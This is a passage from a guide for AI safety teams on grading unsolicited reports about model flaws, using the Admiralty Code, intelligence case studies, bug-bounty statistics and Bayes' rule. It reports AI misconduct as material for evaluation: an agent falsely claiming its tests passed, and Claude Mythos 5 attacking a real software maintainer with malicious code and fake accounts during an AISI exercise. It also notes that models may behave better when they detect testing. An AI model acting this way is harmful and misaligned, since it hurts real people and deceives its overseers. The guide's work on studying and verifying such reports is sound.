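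The DIA branch did not try to check whether Curveball was trustworthy. Its staff saw the branch as a "conduit" and thought validating sources was the analysts' job. The analysts could only judge whether the story was plausible, and it was, because the technical descriptions were detailed and moving production onto vehicles would have been a sensible way to evade inspectors.

In the terms of the Admiralty Code, the analysts graded the information and then used that grade for the source as well. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, described Curveball as a defector "deemed credible". The drafters apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have thought someone had established that he was honest.

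Three other human sources seemed to confirm the story, with one report each. The DIA declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another took back his account in October 2003. The remaining source, who described fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars, also proved problematic. The estimate attributed its finding to "multiple sensitive sources", which hid how much depended on one man. The claim might have qualified for a 1, because the criteria for that grade require sources to be independent but don't require them to be reliable.

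Some of the other support showed only that Iraq could have built the laboratories, not that it had. US contractors built a replica of the design and reportedly found that it worked (Aftergood 2006, *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*). After the invasion, US-led forces found two trailers that the CIA took to be mobile weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs and recognised components like those he had described, so the evidence meant to confirm his story depended partly on his own word. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the war, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. It found no evidence of mobile weapons production.

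Analysts had plenty of warnings about Curveball. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that images of one site showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts dismissed this, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure meant to fool US intelligence. In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of his reporting.

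According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball told him that autumn that the man was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The division chief said he passed this on to three offices but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. The day before Powell's speech, the official who had met Curveball emailed CIA supervisors about the man's hangover and asked how thoroughly anyone had vetted him. Powell did not hear of these doubts. In May 2004, the CIA formally declared Curveball's reporting fabricated.

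A US commission that investigated the affair wrote in 2005 that "being seduced by a human source who is telling lies" is worse than having no human sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. That criticism of the analysts is fair, but the way they presented their evidence did as much damage. In December 2000 they had written that the claim came from a single source and that they could not confirm it. Less than two years later they had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Powell would have learned more from a plain count of the reports: almost 100 from one main source, who was never vetted, and one each from three others.

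### Rerunning the behaviour

An AI company can often reproduce the behaviour that a report describes, whereas US analysts had no way to inspect the laboratories that Curveball described. A successful reproduction is a new observation that does not depend on the sender's honesty, so even a novel claim from a stranger can get a credibility grade of 1 within days.

The team should agree on a definition of failure before the first run, because people who have already seen the results may adjust the definition to suit them. For claim (a), a failure could be any session where the agent states that all tests passed but the log shows that at least one failed or never ran. The definition also has to cover borderline cases, such as when the agent writes that the tests "should pass now", or deletes a failing test and then truthfully reports that the rest passed. To check whether the definition is clear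 enough, two people can label the same twenty sessions separately and compare their answers.

The runs should use the sender's model version and settings. Longpre and colleagues note that even one version of Claude can run in different modes, such as extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. For an agent, the settings also include the tools it can use and any standing instructions from the company or customer. The runs should also use the sender's complete prompts, in the original order, and the code the agent was working on. If the sender can't share the code, the team has to use a substitute, and a run that doesn't reproduce the reported behavior then counts for less.

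The team should also vary the tasks, because claim (a) is about long sessions in general and twenty runs of a single task show only how the agent handles that task.

### How many runs are enough?

A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so one clean run proves very little. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 30% rate in the invented report, the chance of 20 clean runs is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, so 20 clean runs under the right conditions would be strong evidence against the sender's figure.

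Twenty clean runs would be much weaker evidence against the flaw itself, because a flaw with a true rate of 5% would still produce 20 clean runs about 36% of the time.

| True failure rate | Chance of 20 clean runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0008 | 9 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no run fails. Setting (1 − *p*)^20 equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.14, so zero failures in 20 runs leaves a 95% upper bound of about 14%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, here 15%. A failure in one session out of seven would be serious in a tool that developers use all day, so twenty runs without a failure are not a good reason to close the report.

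If instead 3 of the 20 runs fail, the team has confirmed that the flaw exists, but a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 3% to 38%. The sender's 30% could be right or several times too high. A team that needs to know the rate, perhaps to decide whether to withdraw the agent, needs many more runs.

### Why an honest report may not reproduce

A team may be unable to reproduce a real failure because the model has changed since the sender used it, particularly if the company updates it without changing the name that customers see. The sender's account may have had a memory feature that carried over information from earlier conversations. A customer's product may have added instructions that the sender never saw, or the agent may have read a file that triggered the failure. Some failures appear only after hours of work, when the model is relying on a summary of what it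 did earlier. If the failure is rare, the team may have missed it by chance.

How far a clean series lowers the grade should depend on how closely the team matched the sender's conditions. If the team had the exact version, prompts and code, 20 clean runs justify a 5 for the 30% figure. If it had to guess most of them, the grade should stay the same, and the note should list what the team guessed.

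The company may be able to avoid the problem by looking up the original session in its logs, but a log search can also miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The AI agent that ran the scan found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light in August while staff were gathering material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anyone who reports that a search found nothing should therefore state which records it covered.

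### The AISI report on Claude Mythos 5

An outside report about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 shows how corroboration and reproduction work on a real claim. *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a cyber security exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, and it found no resulting harm.

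Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, gives the figure as nine of 43 runs, or 21%, whereas AISI's figure works out at 8%. The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic counted only the runs with Mythos 5 and AISI counted runs with every model.

On the same day, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in which its researchers replayed the worst run. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work and let it continue with simulated tools, so that it could not affect anyone. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an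 attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A replay of one run can't show how general a behaviour is, so the researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. A team that tested the successor by mistake would have about a 6% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 20 runs. The results also depended on the definition of failure, since all eight models tested frequently investigated outside parties but only six ever tried to deliver an attack.

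Corroboration depends on how many origins a claim has, and press stories add none. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), for example, drew on AISI's report. AISI (2026) says that Anthropic performed its analysis independently, but both organisations studied transcripts of the same runs, and they shared and discussed their findings. For what happened in July, there is therefore one set of observations and two readings of it. The second reading is still valuable because Anthropic had a strong reason to dispute a damaging account of its own model. Instead it called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

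The broader claim, that Mythos 5 tends to attack real targets while insisting that they are simulated, deserves a 1 because it has more than one origin. Besides AISI's new scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in Anthropic's testing, where Anthropic found the same bias in the model's reasoning.

The claim that newer models are safer deserves less confidence. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of samples, and Anthropic's later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. A grade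 of 3 seems right, because the measured rates fit the claim but could also result from the models' awareness of being tested. Any company that reruns a reported behaviour could face the same problem, since a model that recognises the rerun as a test may behave better than it did for the sender.

### Grades for the three claims

Claim (a), that the agent falsely reports passing tests in 30% of long sessions, gets a 3. It is logical, and it agrees with some of what the team knows, because developers at several companies have seen coding agents falsely claim success. Nobody else has reported this problem in this language, and no count supports the 30% figure yet. If the team reruns the agent and finds false reports, it gives the flaw a 1, whoever sent the claim, and records the measured rate and its interval in the note.

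Claim (b), that an employee said the company knew, gets a 6. It makes sense, but the team has nothing to compare it with. The company can search its bug reports and test records for the problem without trying to identify the employee. An engineer's bug report from before the message arrived would confirm that somebody at the company knew, but not that senior managers did. Finding nothing would not prove that nobody knew.

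Claim (c), that this will cause serious harm in hospitals, also gets a 6. The number scale suits reports of things that have already happened, and a forecast can't get a 1 until the harm occurs. The forecast itself needs a probability, but the team can grade some of the facts it depends on, such as whether any hospital runs software written with the agent.

| Claim | Grade | What would change the number |
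|---|---|---|
| (a) False test results in 30% of long sessions | F3 | Reruns under the sender's conditions, or the original sessions in the company's logs |
| (b) The company knew | F6 | Bug reports or test records from before the message |
| (c) Serious harm in hospitals | F6 | Evidence that hospitals use such software, and of what checks it passes first |

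## How people misassign and misread the grades

The message about the coding agent now has one F3 and two F6s. A grader may choose the wrong letter or number, or a colleague may misread a correct grade. US Army researchers began measuring both problems in the 1960s, and psychologists who work with intelligence analysts have recently studied them again.

### The B2 habit

The best-known figures on how people give grades come from an Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace described in 1968. They looked at spot reports, the short messages in which units pass on what they have just seen. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises the results. Fewer than half of the reports carried both ratings. Among those that did, 87% paired matching ranks (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone made up 74% of all ratings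 and A1 another 6%, which left 7% for the other four matching pairs and 13% for the thirty pairs that don't match.

Some of this matching could arise even if graders applied the two scales independently, because B2 will be common if most sources are Bs and most claims are 2s. But the percentages limit how much this can explain. If every unmatched rating contained either a B or a 2, pairing letters and numbers at random would have produced matches at most about 69% of the time, well short of 87%.

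The letter and the number went together more often than they would by chance, but that alone doesn't prove that the graders made mistakes. Reliable sources send more true reports, so careful graders would also produce many B2s and few A5s. The mistake is to copy one grade from the other. A grader who knows that the source is a B, and knows nothing else about the subject, should write a 6 for the claim. A 2 is tempting because the source's record is the best available guide to whether the report is true.

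Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978), in *The structure of combat intelligence ratings*, found signs that graders used the source's reliability as a cue to the claim's credibility, but not the reverse. The analysts who handled Curveball's reports did the reverse, taking a plausible story as a sign of an honest source. Both habits produce matching grades, such as B2, so a reader can't tell from the grades which judgement came first.

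When three reports in four get the same grade, the grade no longer helps anyone decide which to open first. An AI company may be more prone to overusing F6. Samet complains that F and 6 give the analyst "an easy way out" of a difficult evaluation. The two F6s in the invented report are defensible because they come with notes on what evidence would change the number. Many F6s without such notes would suggest that graders had stopped trying.

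### Wrong grades and a flow diagram

Samet also reports that Baker and Mace then tested officers taking an intelligence course, comparing their ratings with the "school solution", the answer the course treated as correct. The officers' letters differed from it about one time in seven, and their numbers about half the time. Checking a claim against everything else known is harder than looking up one source's record, which probably explains much of the gap.

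The school solution is only an official answer, and officers who departed from it may sometimes have been right. But if graders match it only half the time, they must often disagree with each other too.

Baker and Mace also gave officers a flow diagram, a fixed series of simple questions that led to a rating, but it did not improve their ratings. A diagram can remind a grader to ask whether other information agrees with the claim, but it can't make that question easier to answer. A safety team that wants a decision tree for its graders should test it first. Two people could grade the same twenty old reports with the tree and another twenty without it, and the team could compare how often they agree.

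### What 37 officers thought the grades meant

Samet studied how 37 Army captains read grades. The captains were near the end of a career course for intelligence officers, and 21 of them had used the scales before, typically for about a year. All 37 answered the same questions in two sessions two weeks apart. Samet excluded another 12 officers who attended both sessions but gave incoherent answers, so the results may overstate how competent officers in general were.

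In one task, the officers imagined a report that their camp would come under attack the next day. For each combination of the letters A to E and the numbers 1 to 5, they gave the chance that the attack would happen. These are their average answers in per cent, with ~ marking approximate figures:

| Credibility | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | ~75 |
| **2** | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
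| **3** | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| **4** | ~55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| **5** | 38 | 31 | ~25 | 19 | 14 |

The credibility number, which Samet calls accuracy, affected answers about twice as much as the reliability letter. One step down the credibility scale lowered the average answer by about 15 percentage points, and one step down the reliability scale lowered it by about 7. The average answer was about 75% for a confirmed claim from an unreliable source (E1), compared with 38% for an improbable claim from a completely reliable source (A5).

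The officers showed the same preference when they had to choose between reports. Samet gave them 100 pairs, with one report predicting an attack on camp X and the other on camp Y. In every pair, one report had the better letter and the other the better number. The officers chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one officer chose the report with the better letter most of the time in both sessions.

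Individual answers varied widely around the averages. They ranged from 88% to 100% for A1, but from about 33% to 100% for E1. When Samet asked about each label on its own, officers put the chance that a report was true anywhere from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". For "not usually reliable", their answers ranged from about 15% to 70%.

The officers agreed much better on the order of the grades. The average correlation between two officers' rankings of the 25 combinations was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. A shared order is enough for sorting a queue, but two managers could still read the same grade as 40% and 80%, so it isn't enough for decisions that depend on how likely a claim is, such as whether to delay a release.

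Individual officers were also sometimes inconsistent. In about a third of cases, an officer chose one report over another but gave them equal probabilities or probabilities that contradicted the choice.

Using the table to convert grades into probabilities would be a mistake, because the 81% for B2 is only what a group of captains thought B2 meant. The reports were imaginary, so nobody could check how many came true.

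### Do readers treat the scales as independent?

Samet also asked the officers to imagine that a computer fault had deleted one of a report's two ratings. They used the surviving rating to estimate the chance of each possible value for the missing one. Ten of the 37 officers gave all six values the same chance whatever the surviving rating was, which Samet counts as treating the two scales as independent.

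But the grades can be independent even if some numbers are more common than others. An officer could think that 2 is the most common number for every kind of source, and the field exercise suggests that would have been closer to the truth. The ten may have been applying the manual's instruction mechanically.

The other 27 officers expected the credibility number to match the reliability letter in rank. If the source was a C, for example, they thought a 3 was most likely and other numbers were less likely the further they were from 3. At the end of the study, 24 of the 37 officers said they could not truly judge reliability and credibility independently.

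Across many reports, it is reasonable to expect reliable sources to make more credible claims. But if a grader copies the credibility number from the reliability letter, a reader who combines the two grades counts the source's reliability twice. A note such as "2; matches two earlier bug reports" shows that the number has its own support.

### How readers treat F

Samet left F and 6 out of the tasks in which officers judged how likely a report was to be true, and told them that "no numerical value could possibly be assigned for them". That is wrong as a guide to decisions, because a company that receives a warning from a stranger has to act on some view of how likely the warning is to be true, even if that view is very uncertain. Meeland and Rhyne had also shown in 1967 that people can weigh such reports, by measuring how much confidence people would place in reports with each of the 36 possible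 pairs of grades, including those with an F or a 6.

F did appear in the task about the computer fault, and there the 27 officers who linked the scales treated it as a bad grade. Their average expectations for a report from an F source were:

| Credibility grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance | 9% | 11% | 13% | 19% | 21% | 27% |

The officers thought a claim from an F source would most likely be graded 6, which is reasonable if claims from unknown sources are often hard to judge. But they also thought a 4 or 5 was twice as likely as a 1 or 2. Their answers to the reverse question were similar. They put the chance that a source was an F at 8% if its claim was graded 1, and at 21% if its claim was graded 5.

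More worryingly, the officers seem to have treated an unknown source (F) the same as a source with a history of false reports (E), except that they thought the unknown source's claims were harder to judge. Leaving out the 6s, they expected about 27% of an F source's claims to get a 1 or 2 and about 55% to get a 4 or 5. Their figures for an E source were almost identical.

The officers were predicting another grader's number, which is different from saying whether they believed the report. Some may have received poor reports from unknown sources, or expected graders to mark such sources harshly. The result comes from one small group and is worth repeating with a direct question about whether the report is true. It still supports the worry that readers take F as the lowest grade.

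In Samet's study, a 3 with no letter beside it got an average of 61%, while an E3 got 40%. A colleague who misreads the F3 on claim (a) of the invented report as an E3 might mark the claim down by about 20 points, although the sender has done nothing to justify it. Writing "F: no record with us" in the ticket takes a few seconds and makes this mistake less likely.

### Do conflicting grades confuse readers?

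A grade such as A5 requires the reader to weigh a high grade for the source against a low one for the claim. Readers might therefore judge A5 less consistently than A1, where both parts agree. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu tested this in 2023 with 57 intelligence analysts in two small experiments. The analysts judged how likely information was to be accurate from its grades alone, and they judged some pairs of grades twice. Their two answers seemed closest together when the letter and number matched.

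A larger test has since cast doubt on that result. Seventy-four analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) each rated six pairs of grades on sliders from 0 to 100. They rated how accurate the information was, how informative it was and how likely they would be to use it, and later rated all three again. Another 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States did the same. The analysts' ratings changed least for partly matching pairs such as A3 and C1, and most for matching pairs such as A1 and E5. The public's ratings also changed least for partly matching pairs, but the difference was clear only in comparison with conflicting pairs such as A5.

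The earlier finding may have come from how Mandel and colleagues scored steadiness. People put A1 near the top of the slider and E5 near the bottom. Someone who first answers 97 can move up by only three points the second time, whereas someone who first answers 50 can move a long way in either direction. The original scoring rule gave better scores to answers near the ends, so the matching pairs could look steadier even if people were no surer what they meant.

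The newer rule gives more weight to small gaps near either end of the slider. On the 2023 data, the average error under this rule was 0.30 for matching pairs, 0.23 for conflicting pairs and 0.20 for partly matching pairs. But the rule is mildly biased in the other direction, against answers near the ends, so these results can't prove that matching grades confuse people.

A fairer comparison uses only pairs that people place near the middle of the slider. In the 2023 data, the matching pair C3 had an average error of 0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades may therefore be slightly harder to read, but the evidence is weak and doesn't justify a safety team changing an accurate A5 to a B4 to reduce the conflict.

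None of these experiments fills the gap Samet left on unknown sources. The larger test used only reliability grades A, C and E with credibility grades 1, 3 and 5. Mandel and colleagues used the same grades in the nine pairs they showed twice to measure consistency.

### How the question changes the answer

The recent experiments also produced different results from Samet's on which grade matters more. Mandel and colleagues found no sign that analysts gave the number extra weight, and in the larger test the letter and the number had about equal influence overall. The 74 analysts did rate E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5. They made no clear distinction between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3, and members of the public made none in any of the three comparisons.

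A change of label may be part of the explanation. Samet's officers saw a 1 described as "confirmed by other sources", which gives a reader a good reason to stop worrying about the source, while participants in the larger test saw the modern label, "completely credible". The label can't explain everything, because Samet's officers also gave E3 a much higher probability than C5, and neither grade contains a 1. Samet's story about an attack on a camp may have drawn the officers' attention to the event, whereas the later participants judged grades with no story attached.

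The wording of the question affected the ratings even within the larger test. When the analysts rated how trustworthy the information was, they gave the source more weight than the claim, so they rated A5 above E1. A manager who asks "do we trust this?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "how likely is this to be true?" Intake staff should use the second question, since the decision depends on the claim. The analysts' accuracy ratings were also the most consistent predictor of whether they would use a piece of information.

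Readers may also fail to revise their judgements when a source's grade changes. Two other experiments gave analysts new information about the reliability of their sources and measured how far they changed their judgements. The analysts were less likely to make significant changes in the experiment with more material, but that experiment also used a five-point reliability scale rather than a two-point one, so the volume of material may not be the only cause. A team that downgrades a sender should recheck every claim that relies on that sender's word.

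### Would AI safety staff do better?

Analysts and the public gave similar results, which suggests that how people combine the grades depends more on ordinary habits of thought than on military training. AI safety staff probably share those habits. Experience seems to help mainly with understanding the wording of the scales. On Samet's quiz about the official labels, officers who had used them scored 71%, and officers who hadn't scored 55%.

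A safety team's graders see a full message, perhaps with logs, and can often rerun the behaviour, so their credibility number has a firmer basis than an officer in a field exercise would have had. But the message may accuse the graders' own employer, or even their own team. None of the experiments asked people to grade an accusation against themselves, and being accused is unlikely to make graders more accurate. The experiments also don't show whether a language model that gives first-pass grades would fall into the B2 habit. A company could check by giving the model the same claims with different senders attached and seeing whether the numbers change.

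### Replacing the code or repairing it

More than 80% of the officers in Samet's study blamed any problems on the people using the scales, but Samet blamed the scales themselves. Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on all available information, including the source's record. Of the 37 officers, 21 also favoured a single scale.

A probability would remove much of the ambiguity, because 70% means the same to every reader who understands percentages. It would also allow finer distinctions, especially for unlikely claims. Samet's officers gave even E5, the worst grade on both scales, an average probability of 14%. Graders can't use the code to express a 1% chance that a claim is true, but if the claim is about a catastrophe, the difference between 1% and 14% could affect how much work people put into it.

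Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting graders to produce accurate probabilities. About 70% of the reports graded at 70% should turn out to be true, and graders would need regular feedback to come close to that. No one had tested the proposal against the old system, either. Like any blended grade, a single probability also does not show whether the doubt is about the source or the claim. Samet partly accepted this point, since he wanted services to continue keeping a reliability record for each source, perhaps with separate records for different subjects.

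Irwin and Mandel propose giving graders more flexible guidance, including a list of questions to ask themselves about the source and the information. This suits the variety of reports that reach an AI company, because the questions that matter for a jailbreak are of little use for a rumour about managers. But the failure of Baker and Mace's flow diagram suggests that good questions don't guarantee good ratings, and reports are hard to compare without a common scale. The list is probably most useful for getting graders to give reasons that a colleague can check.

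Icard has suggested a smaller grid that describes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. Each of the nine combinations has its own description in words, which should reduce misreading. However, none of the three source categories obviously fits an unfamiliar source.

Mandel and Irwin have also proposed pooling several people's judgements. Samet's officers gave probabilities with a standard deviation of 16 points for a claim marked "doubtfully true". If the differences between people are independent, the average of four people's answers has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Pooling does not correct an error that everyone shares, such as reading F as a bad grade.

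The best choice for a safety team is to keep both grades, write a short reason beside each, and add a separate probability for the claim. This takes longer than assigning the bare code, and no experiment has compared the two. Readers who doubt the probability can look at the reasons, which also explain the letter in plain English in case they misunderstand it. For claim (a), the entry might read: "F: no record with us. 3: fits other cases of agents falsely claiming success; no logs or session count yet."

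It would also help to have one person grade the source and another grade the claims from a copy without the sender's details. This addresses the copying that Miron and colleagues found, and an AI company can easily set it up in a ticket system. It would work well for claim (a), which the second grader can assess without knowing who counted the sessions, but less well for claim (b), which depends on what the employee was in a position to know.

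## Estimating how likely a claim from an unknown source is to be true

The entry for claim (a) in the invented report has an F, a 3 and a reason for each, but no probability. A safety team can estimate one in two ways. It can look up how often comparable reports from strangers have turned out to be true. Or it can judge how likely the sender is to be reliable and how likely an unreliable person would be to say the same thing, and work from those judgements.

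### How often strangers are right

Some of the most detailed public confirmation rates come from curl, a free program for transferring data. *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), on project lead Daniel Stenberg's blog daniel.haxx.se, covers the 477 reports curl received between April 2019 and October 2024, when it was paying for valid ones. The maintainers confirmed 73 (15%) as security vulnerabilities. Another 92 (19%) described real bugs that posed no security risk, and 311 (65%) described neither. In *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* (2025), Stenberg, posting as bagder, put the totals at 520 reports and 78 confirmed vulnerabilities, which is still 15%.

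Most of these reports would get an F for the source. According to Stenberg's guide for reporters, in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*, most come from people who have never sent the project anything before, and many use pseudonyms. But five people earned 44 of the 69 rewards that curl had paid by October 2024, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, earned 25. Without those 44, there were 29 confirmed vulnerabilities among 433 reports, or about 7%. The rate for everyone else would be a little higher if the five also sent some reports that failed, but the overall rate of 15% still overstates how often a stranger is right.

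Small samples can mislead. In the week before 21 November 2026, curl received eight reports and confirmed none, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. If 15% of reports are valid, eight in a row will all be invalid about 27% of the time, so that week is weak evidence of whether reports had got worse.

### Have AI-written reports improved?

In 2025 people began sending curl large numbers of false AI-written vulnerability reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened. Stenberg tried requiring senders to declare whether they had used AI, but LWN, a Linux news site, reported that this worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning senders failed because they could open new accounts. curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026.

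The reports then improved quickly. By April the confirmation rate was back to 15% or 16%, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), although curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. In what Stenberg called an unscientific poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared by October, even though all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI. Better tools are probably the main reason, but ending the rewards may also have driven away people who only wanted money.

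AI-written reports now tend to be right about the facts and wrong about their importance. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results:

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerability | Real bug, but no vulnerability | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 reports, April 2019 to October 2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
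| 45 findings from OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

About 91% of the scanner's findings pointed to a real problem, compared with 35% of the earlier reports. The share that curl accepted as vulnerabilities was slightly lower, partly because the project had recently tightened its definition. A confirmation rate therefore means little unless the team states which claim it confirmed. An AI company needs one rate for claims that a model behaves in a certain way and another for claims that the behavior is dangerous.

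A source with a low rate of true claims can still be useful. In September, an Anthropic employee using the same scanner found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, and the security team confirmed it within hours.

A demonstration of a flaw is weaker evidence than it used to be. Stenberg notes that producing one was once a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". A demonstration still helps a great deal if the team runs it and it works.

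### What GitHub and Google changed

Other companies have responded to the flood without publishing figures as useful as curl's. From 27 July 2026, GitHub at least halved its public bug bounty rewards and cut the payment for critical flaws from between $20,000 and $30,000 to a fixed $10,000, according to Krčmář, in *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb*. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, linked the change to AI, while GitHub's own announcement, Cassell's *Next chapter* (2026), presented it as a way to improve researchers' experience. GitHub also has an invitation-only VIP tier, which lets it treat people with a record differently from strangers, but we can't tell from the new rewards how often either group is right.

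On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were not valid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google had already warned in March about hallucinated bugs and low-impact reports.

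This seems to contradict Stenberg's account of the same month, but both could be right. Google was still paying for reports, which attracts people who submit whatever a tool gives them. "Not valid" may also cover real bugs that are too minor for a reward, and four out of five of the scanner's findings at curl were of that kind.

A programme may also close because it receives too many good reports. Curl refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 because its maintainers were exhausted, even though the quality of reports was high. When the Internet Bug Bounty paused its payments that spring, HackerOne explained that people were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. A safety team shouldn't treat these closures as evidence that reports from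 strangers are usually false.

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026 and began paying a multiple of the basic sum for high-quality reports. The company particularly values a reliable proof of concept, a working demonstration that shows when someone could exploit a reported flaw.

### Why software rates may not apply to AI risk

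Curl's code is among the most closely examined in the world, so an unknown source has little chance of finding anything new in it. AI models misbehave in so many ways that an unknown source who reports an odd output may well be right more than 15% of the time, though one who reports a looming catastrophe may be right much less often.

Most security reports are confirmed or rejected, but a claim that managers knew about a problem may never be settled. Counting all unresolved claims as false makes a team's confirmation rate too low, while leaving them out means the rate covers only claims that are easy to check.

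The senders also face different risks. A bounty hunter risks a few hours of work for a reward, while an employee who leaks a document may lose their job. An AI company that rules on accusations against itself has a reason to find them false, which doesn't apply in the same way to a maintainer reviewing a bug report.

A team with no record of its own can borrow a confirmation rate from software reports and let its own results gradually replace it. For instance, it could start as if it had already checked ten reports and confirmed one. If it then checks 20 reports and confirms six, its estimate becomes (1 + 6) / (10 + 20), or 23%. It should keep separate counts for different kinds of claim, even though each count will grow slowly.

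For claim (a), the curl figures suggest a first estimate of around 7% to 15%, before taking into account what the sender said.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 2% means odds of 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. The rule is:

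odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a message is five times more likely to arrive if the claim is true than if it is false, its arrival raises the odds from 1:49 (a probability of 2%) to 5:49 (about 9%). Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

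*From Unreliable Sources* connects the rule to the Admiralty Code. Tucker treats information credibility as the probability of a claim before the new report, and source reliability as the likelihood of the report given the claim. This interpretation doesn't fully match the code, because a credibility grade of 1 also depends on confirmation by other sources. But Tucker correctly objects that the code never combines the two values.

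An analyst who doesn't weigh a claim's prior plausibility together with the source's word can go wrong in either direction. Tucker blames some failures, including the belief in Iraq's mobile laboratories, on trusting a source without first asking how plausible the story was. In 1973 Israeli intelligence made the opposite mistake when it held to its earlier view and ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack.

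### A simple model of an unknown source

To use Bayes' rule on a stranger's message, the team needs a likelihood ratio for someone it knows almost nothing about. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out a simple model for this in 2003. They assume that a source is either reliable, and makes the claim only if it is true, or unreliable, and makes it with a fixed probability whether or not it is true. The model needs three numbers:

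- *h*: the probability of the claim before the report arrives
- *r*: the probability that the source is reliable
- *a*: the probability that an unreliable source would make this claim anyway

For claim (a), suppose the team sets *h* at 0.02. Coding agents sometimes misreport their tests, but a rate near 30% in long sessions would be hard for customers to miss, so the team would have thought the claim unlikely before it received the message.

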